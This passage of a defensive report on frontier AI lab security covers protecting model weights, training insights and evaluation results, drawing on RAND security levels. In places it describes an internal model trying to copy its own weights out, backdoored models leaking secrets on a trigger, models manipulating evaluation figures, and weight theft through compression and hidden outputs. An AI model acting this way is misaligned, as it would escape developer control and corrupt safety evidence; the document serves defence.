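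Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip sets aside a sealed area that the machine's other software, and even its administrator, cannot read. In RAND's level 4 design, the key to the weights never leaves the sealed area, which runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and that code outputs only the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not yet ready for production and the graphics chips of the time did not resist physical attacks.

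### Letting people use weights without reading them

All of this fails if an insider has permission to open the file. At level 3, RAND therefore stops even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, except on an isolated network. It suggests three ways for them to keep working:

- **Reviewed functions.** Customers can only send text and receive text. Researchers who tune the model get functions that run it and return the signals they need for training.
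- **Free use with a capped output.** Researchers can run any code they like on the server, but results come out slowly, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers can do anything with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Reviewing functions takes skill, because a harmless-looking one can leak the whole model. RAND's example is a function that returns the weight at a given position, which someone could call repeatedly to get every weight. An isolated room is the most flexible arrangement but costs more and is hard to provide for many people. The controls also make safety research harder. RAND noted that popular software for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, gives full access to the weights and so satisfies none of the three options.

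At level 3, RAND also limits access to 100 people for capped output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. Some of its experts said weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

Dean's assumption that 0.5 per cent of staff are spies allows a rough estimate of what the limits achieve. The chance of at least one spy is about 39 per cent among 100 people and 10 per cent among 20. If two people must approve every copy, a thief needs two spies among the 20, and the chance of that is under 0.5 per cent. This assumes that spies are independent of each other and that none of them can trick a colleague or borrow a login. Two-person approval therefore makes a small group much safer with little effort. Anthropic included it among the more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 protections.

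### Limits on outbound data

The minimum time needed to send a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 1-terabyte weights file is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second takes about 22 hours. If the developer limits the connection to 1 megabit per second, sending the file takes about 93 days. Sending a 20-kilobyte note describing a training technique takes 0.16 seconds even at the lower speed.

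RAND's level 4 is much stricter. At this level, RAND suggests capping all data leaving the protected machines each year at about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte file, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
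| Weights cut from 16 bits each to 4 | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 5 years |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days | 15 months |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 10 weeks |
| A small research model | 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 5 months |
| A note describing a technique | 20 kilobytes | 0.0016 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 13 seconds |

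Limits on outbound data can protect weights well but do little to protect algorithmic insights, because any limit that leaves a connection usable would let a 20-kilobyte note through quickly.

The table's figures are for a thief who has one connection, uses all of it without a break and needs the whole file. A real thief would probably go more slowly, to hide among legitimate traffic, but could go faster by using several connections at once, so RAND's level 4 cap applies to all connections together. The figures also depend on the thief being unable to change the limit or walk out with a disk. Level 4 guards against both by enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster, and by banning devices near the machines.

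Anthropic has also introduced limits on outbound data. It enforces them in its network rather than in hardware, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models used inside AI companies. An attacker who took control of the network equipment might be able to remove the limits.

### How far a thief could shrink the file

RAND advised developers to calculate limits as if each weight took up only 4 bits, because models still work fairly well at that precision. It also warned that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. To allow for further tricks, it recommended treating the effective size of the file as at most a tenth of its actual size. The 5 per cent cap for a 1-terabyte model would then be 5 gigabytes a year instead of 50.

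Later research supports this caution. A company that serves customers needs a compressed model to run well immediately, whereas a thief can spend time repairing it afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much more compression this allows. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it briefly. It then scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. They describe the compression as 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold.

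A model with 7 billion weights fared worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues also found signs that a model with 70 billion weights might survive 160-fold compression, but they checked only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not the model's answers. The 100-fold row in the table is therefore a warning about what may become possible, since nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work after so much compression.

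Slowing a theft gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues estimated how long a thief who already controlled a server would need to smuggle out a model with 1.8 trillion weights by hiding them in its ordinary answers to a very large number of accounts. On their assumptions, if the model produces only text, the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If the model also produces images, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. However, neither model they tested could be compressed 32-fold without a clear loss of accuracy.

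A thief can hide far more stolen data in images than in text. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model from those that send finished images or audio to customers, so that the servers with the weights need only a low-bandwidth connection.

They also tested changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They tried constantly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but this failed against an attacker who knew how to undo the changes. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was made worked better. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, though nobody had tried to remove it deliberately. A watermark can help the developer work out which copy leaked, but it can't prevent the theft.

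### Why experts disagree about output caps

Some of RAND's experts called limits on output incredibly useful, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The disagreement makes more sense in light of the number of users. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a cap of 50 gigabytes a year is enough for about 4,600 users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the weights file.

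A strict cap is therefore practical for a research team or a modest group of staff, but not for a popular public service. Compressing the text would help, but not nearly enough. A public service has to rely more on sealed hardware, narrow interfaces and limits on each account.

Quotas for researchers need the same check. RAND suggests, as an example, 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. A thief who took over all 50 could copy out a 1-terabyte weight file in 20 months, or in about five weeks if it were compressed to a sixteenth of its size. That rate is far above the total limit RAND suggests for the same kind of access, which is 1 per cent of the file a year. The developer should set the total first and then divide it among the researchers.

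### What each level adds

The imaginary developer's Basic, Restricted and Critical tiers correspond to WSL2, WSL3 and WSL4. The table lists only what each level adds to the one below. The figures are RAND's examples rather than fixed rules.

| Level | Storage and encryption | Access | Outbound data | Testing and backup defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSL2 | Servers only, 256-bit encryption, managed keys | Relevant staff, using hardware security keys, with every use logged | No cap; encrypted connections | Outside experts try to break in |
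| WSL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines | No direct reading except on an isolated network; 20 to 100 people for each kind of access | 1 per cent of file size a year where staff run their own code | A top outside team tests with staff logins; two independent layers |
| WSL4 | Physically separate machines, confidential computing | Special-purpose hardware at every interface; a day's delay before changes to its code | 5 per cent a year over all connections, enforced in hardware | Staff stage thefts of the weights; four independent layers |
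| WSL5 | A fully isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody works alone; no way to recover a lost key | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, including disks and paper | Eight independent layers |

An *independent layer* is a defence that should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for more of these layers at higher levels because states are likely to know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

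WSL2 is mostly ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps, but it does not cover insider threats. WSL3 adds protection against insiders, so it heavily restricts reading and copying the weights. At WSL4, the developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and needs a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto product decisions. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet WSL4's storage requirements.

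RAND said in 2024 that WSL5 was not yet achievable. It wanted companies to be able to run models inside a version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses secret keys but cannot output them. It knew of no version that worked for AI models. Thiergart said in 2025 that it was still unclear whether a company could serve a model at all at level 5.

RAND's experts largely agreed about WSL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the WSL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A developer that formally meets WSL4 should therefore still test whether its own staff can get the weights out.

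### The five settings

RAND's five settings call for different combinations of these controls.

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data about the weights, so a tight limit on traffic between them would stop training. The developer has to put the barrier around the whole data centre. Research needs the widest choice of interfaces, because some experiments need only the model's answers, while others need its internal values. For WSL5, RAND expected training and at least some research to take place on a fully isolated network.

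In *internal deployment*, staff can use the same narrow text interface as customers, and the developer can keep the system off the public internet. But the model may also write code and have access to training systems. Thiergart warns that companies must treat such models as a new type of insider that might try to copy their own weights out. Limits on outbound data would slow this copying just as they would slow theft by a person. These limits work only if the model can't change them, so the developer should not let it edit the code that controls access to its own weights.

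A *public interface* can't be isolated from strangers. RAND's measures include limiting how fast each account can use the model, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts and, at WSL4, adding slight noise to detailed outputs that might help someone reconstruct the weights. These measures also make it harder, but not impossible, to copy a model's abilities from its answers.

On-premises installations are the hardest to protect because the customer controls the machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released for these installations. The weights arrive encrypted. Before they can run, the customer's chips have to produce signed evidence of the hardware and software in use. A separate program, the key broker, checks the evidence and releases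 the decryption key only if the developer's conditions are met. The developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. But the public demonstration uses made-up evidence, and the standard's test suite skips the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. Pogorelec also describes a more basic limit, which is that the broker cannot tell a forged signature from a real one if an attacker has extracted the chip's signing key. A customer with the chips on its own premises has plenty of time alone with them, so the developer should not install a Critical model on the premises of anyone it would not trust with the weights.

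### Tiers among checkpoints

A developer may have hundreds of checkpoints, and protecting them all at WSL4 would be wasteful. The imaginary developer sorts them as follows.

| Model | Main reason | Tier and level |
|---|---|---|
| Newest frontier checkpoint | More capable than anything a thief could get elsewhere | Critical, WSL4 |
| Frontier version with safeguards removed | Answers dangerous requests for anyone who can log in | Critical, WSL4, with very few users |
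| Frontier version trained to misbehave for safety research | As capable as the original, and harmful if someone deploys it by mistake | Critical, WSL4 |
| Retired model, still better than free downloads | Some value to criminals and rivals, but no serious help with weapons | Restricted, WSL3 |
| Small research model, weaker than free downloads | Little value to a thief | Basic, WSL2 |

Developers often have versions of a model without safeguards, because safety teams need to test what the model can do without them. A capable thief who steals the weights can remove safeguards with further training, so their absence matters much more when someone gains access to the model without copying it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. If a group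 like this reached a version without safeguards, it could ask for dangerous help immediately, without stealing the weights. The developer therefore has to control who can use such a version as tightly as who can copy it.

A model used only inside the company may need the most protection. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that companies keep their best models to themselves for months before release, so a state that wants to catch up with the frontier has to steal an unreleased one. The theft is worth more if the model can do AI research, because the thief can use it to build the next model.

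OpenAI's framework applies extra safeguards to any model that reaches its Critical capability threshold, whether or not the company releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that a company may never test some internal versions against such a threshold. It proposes that companies list all their internal models and run an automatic first check on each one, covering what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach and what a thief could do with it. Any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one would get protection against at least OC4 attackers.

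This is a sensible default, and it may cost less than it seems. An internal model has no public customers, so the developer can cap the model's output and cut off most outside connections without losing sales. But internal use alone does not justify strong protection, because the small research model in the table is also internal and its theft would do almost no harm.

### When protection can end

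A developer can stop protecting a model's weights after publishing them, but only the published version. If the developer later trains the same model to be better at hacking, the new weights need their own sensitivity rating.

A model withdrawn from sale may still need its security controls. If it can help someone make a pathogen, it remains dangerous until models that anyone can download give the same help. The developer should compare it with those models on the dangerous capability itself, because a downloadable model with a better average score may still be worse at virology. The EU code's exemption for models less capable than a downloadable one is a reasonable starting point, but the developer should also check whether the old weights would reveal a technique it still wants to keep secret.

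If the developer has no further use for a retired model, deleting it is safer than guarding it for years. The registry shows which copies and backups to erase. If every copy is encrypted, destroying all the keys also makes any forgotten backup unreadable.

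## Controls for algorithmic insights

The hypothetical developer placed its full training recipe in the Critical tier, alongside its frontier checkpoint, but it can't protect the two in the same way. People have to know a technique to use it, and although the developer can destroy the checkpoint's encryption keys, it can't erase what its researchers remember.

The most detailed guidance on this problem is the July 2026 RAND report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They recommend dividing the secrets into *compartments*, sets of information open only to named people who need them. Some people must still know each secret, but the company tries to ensure that few people know many of them.

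### How RAND set the insight levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part asynchronously. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched academic, commercial and government literature for past thefts, espionage cases and evidence of algorithmic progress.

The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each method of attack and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers converted the combined answers into five-point scores. They calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences. For example, if the experts thought a criminal syndicate could carry out an attack that the draft level 3 would not stop, level 3 was too weak. After drafting the levels, the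 researchers asked for corrections from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

This is a careful summary of expert opinion, which is much weaker evidence than a trial of the controls. The study did not compare leaks at companies with and without compartments, or test whether a hired team could steal a planted secret at each level. The panel was also small. If a random sample of 20 experts split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, and this panel was not random. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full feasibility scores, but the appendix does not include them, so nobody outside the project can see how close the votes were.

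Eight of the experts specialised in security engineering or security leadership, three in hardware, three in human spying and only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge how a thief would get in than how much a defence would slow researchers down.

### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods of attack in nine categories, which range from exploiting software flaws to armed break-ins. Thirty-eight of the methods come from RAND's earlier report on weights. The other six are specific to insights, mostly because a thief can hear, see or remember an insight:

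- A former employee may pass on a technique, perhaps without realising that it was secret.
- A skilled questioner may draw a technique out of a researcher in friendly conversation at a conference.
- Someone outside the building may watch or listen with a telescope, drone or directional microphone.
- Someone who gets inside may leave a recorder in a meeting room.
- Someone sitting nearby may read a researcher's screen.
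- An attacker may tamper with training data so that a model copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a chosen trigger.

Reading sensitive information off screens can be easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies, in which testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts, finishing nearly half of them within 15 minutes. The attack through training data is more speculative. Anthropic has shown that a behaviour can stay dormant in a model until a trigger appears and can survive safety training, but the behaviour in that experiment was writing insecure code, not stealing secrets.

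The experts worried most about people. Their concerns included bribery, blackmail, job candidates trained by a spy agency, and employees who say too much. Only three of the 20 experts specialised in human spying, so the ranking probably reflects more than the panel's interests. It also fits the public record, in which several suspects were employees.

The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could use some of the methods, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, deceiving staff, and tampering with open-source software. These methods succeed mostly because the defender is careless, so a developer should deal with them before paying for soundproofed rooms. The experts may have underestimated what an amateur can do, because their workshop took place before an AI agent solved RAND's hacking exercises for less than $20.

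### The five insight levels

The table shows the main measures that each insight level adds to the one below.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Test models off the public internet; intrusion detection; confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted, centrally managed devices; exit procedures for leavers; security training | Small |
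| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments; sensitivity labels; limits on copying and screenshots; background checks; software that flags unusual behaviour by staff | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; slower sharing between teams |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material; shielded and soundproofed rooms | No phones or Wi-Fi in secure areas; remote work only from approved sites; travel approval; searches on leaving |
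| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Isolated, hardened buildings; government-style clearances; different suppliers for different compartments | No remote work; nobody in two of the top compartments; possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers already have most of ISL1 and ISL2, or should want them. They compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors and other regulated firms already do. This comparison is good evidence that a company can operate at ISL3, but not that it can do fast-moving AI research at that level.

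Some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may need government help. Brundage's objection that many essential staff at American AI companies are not citizens applies to ISL5's clearances.

The higher levels take a long time to reach. A company may need years to build and accredit an isolated site, but the imaginary developer's month-two trick may be valuable for only a year and will probably be common knowledge by the time the site is ready. A developer therefore has to choose its buildings and vetting for the insights it expects to have in a few years, without knowing what they will be.

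### One recipe at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company whose training team has a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. Dr Chen, who works on another team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

Without controls, an employee can paste a whole training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of colleagues can read, and one of them can download it to her laptop. A thief needs only one of those employees' accounts. Afterwards, the company has no way to find out how many copies exist.

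At ISL1, Chen reads the recipe in the training team's internal repository. The company encrypts and logs its communications, but any employee can open any team's files, so an attacker with one stolen password could read them all.

At ISL2, Chen can't open the repository. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This gives Chen what she needs. A thief who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's files, but not the recipe. However, this barrier depends entirely on managers' judgement and habits.

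At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that gives no hint of its contents. The training team's is ALPINE and Chen's team's is SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner authorises the transfer to SUMMIT, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. This monitoring would also make it easy to notice an insider who tried to collect material from many compartments.

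At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that identifies it as hers, and the operating system tags any document she makes from it and restricts where she can send it. A thief with full control of SUMMIT's servers still can't read ALPINE's files, because those are encrypted with different keys. The company can also plant *canary traps*, slightly altered versions of a recipe that reveal who leaked it, though it would have to choose alterations that don't ruin a colleague's training run. A hidden marker doesn't help if the leaker repeats the recipe from memory, but the leaker might still repeat an altered detail.

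At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. An administrator without access to technical content passes on her request. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their secure site, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. A state that had taken over all of SUMMIT's computers would learn nothing about the recipe itself. It would need a separate operation against ALPINE, such as recruiting someone who works there.

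Compartments work unusually well in this example because Chen needs only a summary. The month-two trick, training on the hardest material last, is harder to compartmentalize. The people who prepare the data have to order it by difficulty, so any useful instruction to them reveals the trick. The imaginary developer has to bring the data team into the compartment and accept that more people will know.

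### What compartments achieve

Central storage protects weights by limiting the places a thief can steal them from. Algorithmic insights are too scattered to protect this way, as OpenAI found in 2023 when a hacker took design details from a staff forum. Compartmentalizing them limits how much a thief can learn from any one account or person.

Dean's assumption that 0.5 per cent of staff are spies gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose the imaginary developer has 200 researchers and divides its insights into five equally valuable sets. It could let everyone see everything, or put 40 people in each of five compartments. It could also give 20 senior researchers access to all five and divide the other 180 equally among the compartments.

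| Arrangement | Chance of at least one spy | Average share of insights lost | Chance that spies learn everything | Pairs of researchers who can talk freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 63% | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| Five separate compartments | 63% | 18% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Five compartments, with 20 people in all of them | 63% | 24% | 10% | 35% |

Compartments reduce the damage from a leak but leave the chance of one at 63 per cent, because the company employs the same people. With five separate compartments, a spy typically learns a fifth of the company's insights, and the company loses them all only if every compartment has a spy.

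The 20 senior researchers undo much of this protection against a total loss, because a single spy among them could reveal everything. ISL5 therefore bars people from belonging to more than one of the top compartments. But AI research often depends on combining ideas. Somebody planning a training run has to know how a new architecture, a new way of cleaning data and a new optimiser affect one another. If nobody is allowed to know all three, the company may never find the best combination.

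The last column overstates the loss, since most pairs of researchers would never have needed to discuss their work. But a manager can't tell in advance which conversations would have mattered.

Where a company draws the boundaries between compartments therefore matters more than how many it draws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible divisions, such as separating research prototypes from production systems, or general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities, but leave the choice to each company. A sensible rule for the imaginary developer would be to keep people who must combine ideas every week in the same compartment, and to separate groups that usually need only a summary of each other's work.

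An AI coding assistant that can search the company's entire codebase can defeat all of these boundaries, because it may reproduce one compartment's method in a suggestion to someone in another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify this as a method of attack and cite a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let researchers extract code and secrets from private repositories in 2025. A developer that uses compartments should limit each assistant's access to that of the person using it. At ISL4, the developer must also stop using assistants that send code to an outside company.

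### What secrecy costs

The experts disagreed most about measures that would disrupt work or change a company's culture. A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell whether the insights are worth that disruption. Suppose compartments slow the imaginary developer's research by 10 per cent, and its methods would otherwise double in efficiency every eight months, as the field's have done on average. After a year it would be 1.2 months behind where it could have been, and would need about 11 per cent more computing to reach the same performance. That would add about $33 million to a training budget of $300 million.

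In return, five separate compartments cut the average share of insights lost from 63 to 18 per cent. They would pay for themselves in the first year if losing all the insights would cost the company more than about $73 million. If spies were only a tenth as common as Dean assumed, that threshold would rise to about $440 million. The lag would also grow each year. Nobody has good figures for the number of spies or the size of the slowdown, so two experts could make the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

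The panel also split over advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding that stops computers from leaking radio signals. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted these were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may have trusted the defences it knew best. The intelligence specialists have probably seen attacks that never became public, but they may be used to employers for whom money and speed matter less.

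The recorder found in OpenAI's conference room is some evidence that physical security is worthwhile, though mainly in its cheaper forms. A search found the device, and radio shielding would not have stopped it from recording. The incident also suggests a gap in RAND's scheme. ISL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but none of the measures it adds for insights specifically addresses hidden recorders. The scheme doesn't ban unapproved electronics in secure research areas until ISL4. A company at ISL3 could reasonably adopt that ban early for the rooms where it discusses its best techniques.

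OpenAI's use of compartments provides some evidence of how they hinder work in practice. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was using "information tenting", which limited staff to projects for which they had clearance. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff on the project could discuss it only with others who had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the arrangement as walling off code, data and even conversations between teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* recounted that some staff found the early restrictions almost unworkable and that OpenAI later refined them.

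All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another, and none of them measures how much work the company lost. Still, they suggest that a company can keep doing leading research with compartments if it is willing to adjust them. They also show that a compartment may be useful only briefly. Brundage noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar approach to reasoning models a few months after OpenAI demonstrated its own.

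Physicists had a similar argument about nuclear fission. Edward Teller and others wanted to continue the research but keep the results secret from the Nazis, while Niels Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". Aschenbrenner quotes the exchange in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that AI secrets will soon deserve the same protection as designs for bombers and submarines. Brundage argues that a decades-old weapon system can keep its value under strict controls, but AI research needs conversation and access, so extreme measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. His point is persuasive for ISL5 but much less so for ISL2, which does not restrict most conversations.

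Secrecy towards outsiders has a separate drawback, mainly for the rest of the field. Google published the transformer in an open paper. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the paper's wide circulation greatly accelerated the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. Google has since shared little about the inner workings of its Gemini models. The field has good reason to want openness after this episode, though Google also has good reason to prefer secrecy.

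The case for openness is stronger for techniques that make models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post that describes itself as speculative in places, reports that multiple sources point to leading companies keeping at least some safety research to themselves. If a safety technique doesn't also make models more capable, a leak would do little harm and might do some good, so a developer should put it in the Basic tier or publish it. At ISL4, the company reviews papers and posts that might touch on sensitive insights, and reviewers could easily hold back safety work too unless told not to.

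### Setting separate levels for insights and weights

Each ISL builds on the security level for weights with the same number, so RAND's tables for insights list only measures that are new or substantially different. A company that followed only the ISL3 list would miss basic measures such as multi-factor authentication, which come from the levels for weights.

A company that followed RAND's example of WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights would protect its weights strongly, but would give much lighter protection to the laptops, chat channels and meetings where people discuss its techniques.

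This combination suits a company that mainly fears criminals, who have little use for a training recipe. A state with its own large computing cluster, however, could avoid the vault, steal the recipe from a researcher's laptop and train a comparable model. Against that state, the company's defences are not much better than ISL2, so the imaginary developer wants level 4 for both its checkpoint and its recipe.

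The developer doesn't need ISL4 for every insight. Its small inference trick is in the Basic tier, so ISL2 is enough for it. But ISL4's most disruptive rules apply to people and rooms, so rating insights separately helps little if the same researchers handle all of them in the same office. Suppose 30 of the developer's 200 researchers need the full recipe. If those 30 have their own workspace and devices, the other 170 can avoid the searches and travel approvals. If they are spread across every team, almost everyone will have to follow ISL4's rules.

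The developer can't reach ISL4 quickly, and RAND doesn't rank the measures within a level, so the developer has to choose the order. It could start by bringing the 30 researchers up to ISL3, then add the ISL4 measures that need no construction, such as two-person access to the complete recipe and a ban on phones in rooms where they discuss it. Soundproofing and shielding can follow if the developer still expects to hold secrets that a state would spend $10 million to steal. Until then, its register should list the recipe's target as OC4 and its current protection as only OC3.

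## Controls for internal analyses

RAND has published security levels for weights and for insights, but not for internal analyses, so the imaginary developer has to use one of those scales for its analyses. The insight levels fit better because analyses, like insights, exist in documents, messages and people's memories. But regulators and outside evaluators need to read many of a company's analyses, while few need its training recipe. A false analysis can also do serious harm even if no one steals it, because companies use test results to decide whether to release a model.

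### What a reader could do with the document

Some analyses need only ordinary business confidentiality, while others need as much protection as the developer's best algorithmic insights. The developer can tell them apart by asking what a thief could do with each one.

| Analysis | What a thief could do with it | Usual tier and level |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate scores | Learn slightly early how good a model is | Basic, ISL2 |
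| Capability forecasts and release plans | Time a rival launch or a theft | Restricted until release, ISL3 |
| Scaling fits | Predict the results of larger training runs | Restricted, ISL3, or higher if they contain a major discovery |
| Ablation results | Pick out the techniques that work | The same as the techniques tested |
| Dangerous-capability transcripts | Follow harmful instructions | Restricted, ISL3, or Critical if a state is likely to want them |
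| Findings about weak safeguards | Get dangerous answers from the model | Restricted until repaired, ISL3 |
| Findings about unpatched systems | Break in and steal other assets | Critical until patched, ISL4 |

An average score over hundreds of test questions reveals none of the questions or answers, and companies usually publish such scores at release anyway. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that published benchmark results can partly reveal a new model's architecture.

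Forecasts are more useful to a thief. A rival that knows the release date can launch a week earlier, and a spy can work out when a theft would be most worthwhile. The final EU code (Samwald et al.) requires companies that sign it to write some of these forecasts, including estimates of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached.

A rival that obtains a developer's scaling fit can tell how far behind it is. Suppose the fit shows that the error rate of the developer's models falls by 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in training compute. A rival whose own error rate falls by only 9 per cent would learn that the developer has better methods, and could predict how good the developer's next model will be.

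*Ablation results* come from tests that remove one component of a model or training method to measure its effect. They can be a company's most valuable analyses. Suppose a company spends $250,000 on each of 40 tests and finds that only three components help. A thief who reads the results learns which three to copy and avoids spending $9.25 million testing the other 37. The results therefore belong in the same compartment as the techniques.

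The score from a dangerous-capability test is much safer to share than the transcripts. Knowing that a model completed 31 of 100 tasks doesn't enable anyone to grow a pathogen. The developer can therefore share the score widely and tightly restrict access to the transcripts.

An analysis of a system's weaknesses is most dangerous before they are fixed. A staff member of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help an intruder, and perhaps also a misbehaving agent that could read it, so the developer should keep such lists where its agents cannot access them.

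An analysis can also leak through a model trained on it. At ISL2, someone must review sensitive evaluation data before the company trains a model on it, and the company can use that model only within the same security boundary as the data. Otherwise, a public model might repeat part of a dangerous transcript to a customer.

### Keeping results accurate

Suppose the imaginary developer requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 of 100 pathogen-related tasks. Its new model completes 31, but the report to the directors lists 13, so they approve the release without the safeguards. The false score leads to a dangerous model going on sale, which is worse than the embarrassment a leak of the true score would have caused.

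A manager who wants to meet a launch date might deliberately change a figure in an internal analysis, or a tired analyst might transpose two digits. An AI model could also alter the figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) warns that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

Honest errors already occur in internal analyses. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

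The insight levels cover integrity only where it affects secrecy, so the developer has to add its own integrity controls. It can start by separating permission to read a result from permission to change it. For example, it can let everyone in the company read the benchmark table but let only the evaluation software write to it.

When a test finishes, the software can compute a *hash* of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the result is the one the software produced. The signature should cover the raw answers, the test questions, the settings and the hash of the model file as well as the score. If it covered only the score, somebody could test a weaker checkpoint and present its score as a stronger checkpoint's. Neither the evaluation team nor the model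 should be able to use the secret key.

Versioning preserves the history of a result. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest append-only change logs for critical data, which let staff add a correction but not erase the earlier entry. ISL4 adds write-once storage media. The developer should also log who opens or changes each report, and keep the log where the evaluation team can't edit it. If someone changes a score from 31 to 13 the night before a board meeting, the directors can then find out who did it.

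A signature can't show that a test was sound, so a different team should re-run any test that could decide a release. Models don't give the same answers every time, so the two scores will rarely match exactly. If the 100 tasks are independent, two properly conducted runs of a model with a 31 per cent success rate would differ by more than about 13 points only one time in 20. A re-run would therefore probably expose a false score of 13 per cent for that model, but not a change from 22 to 19 per cent, which is enough to avoid the safeguards. With 1,000 tasks, that 13-point margin would shrink to about four.

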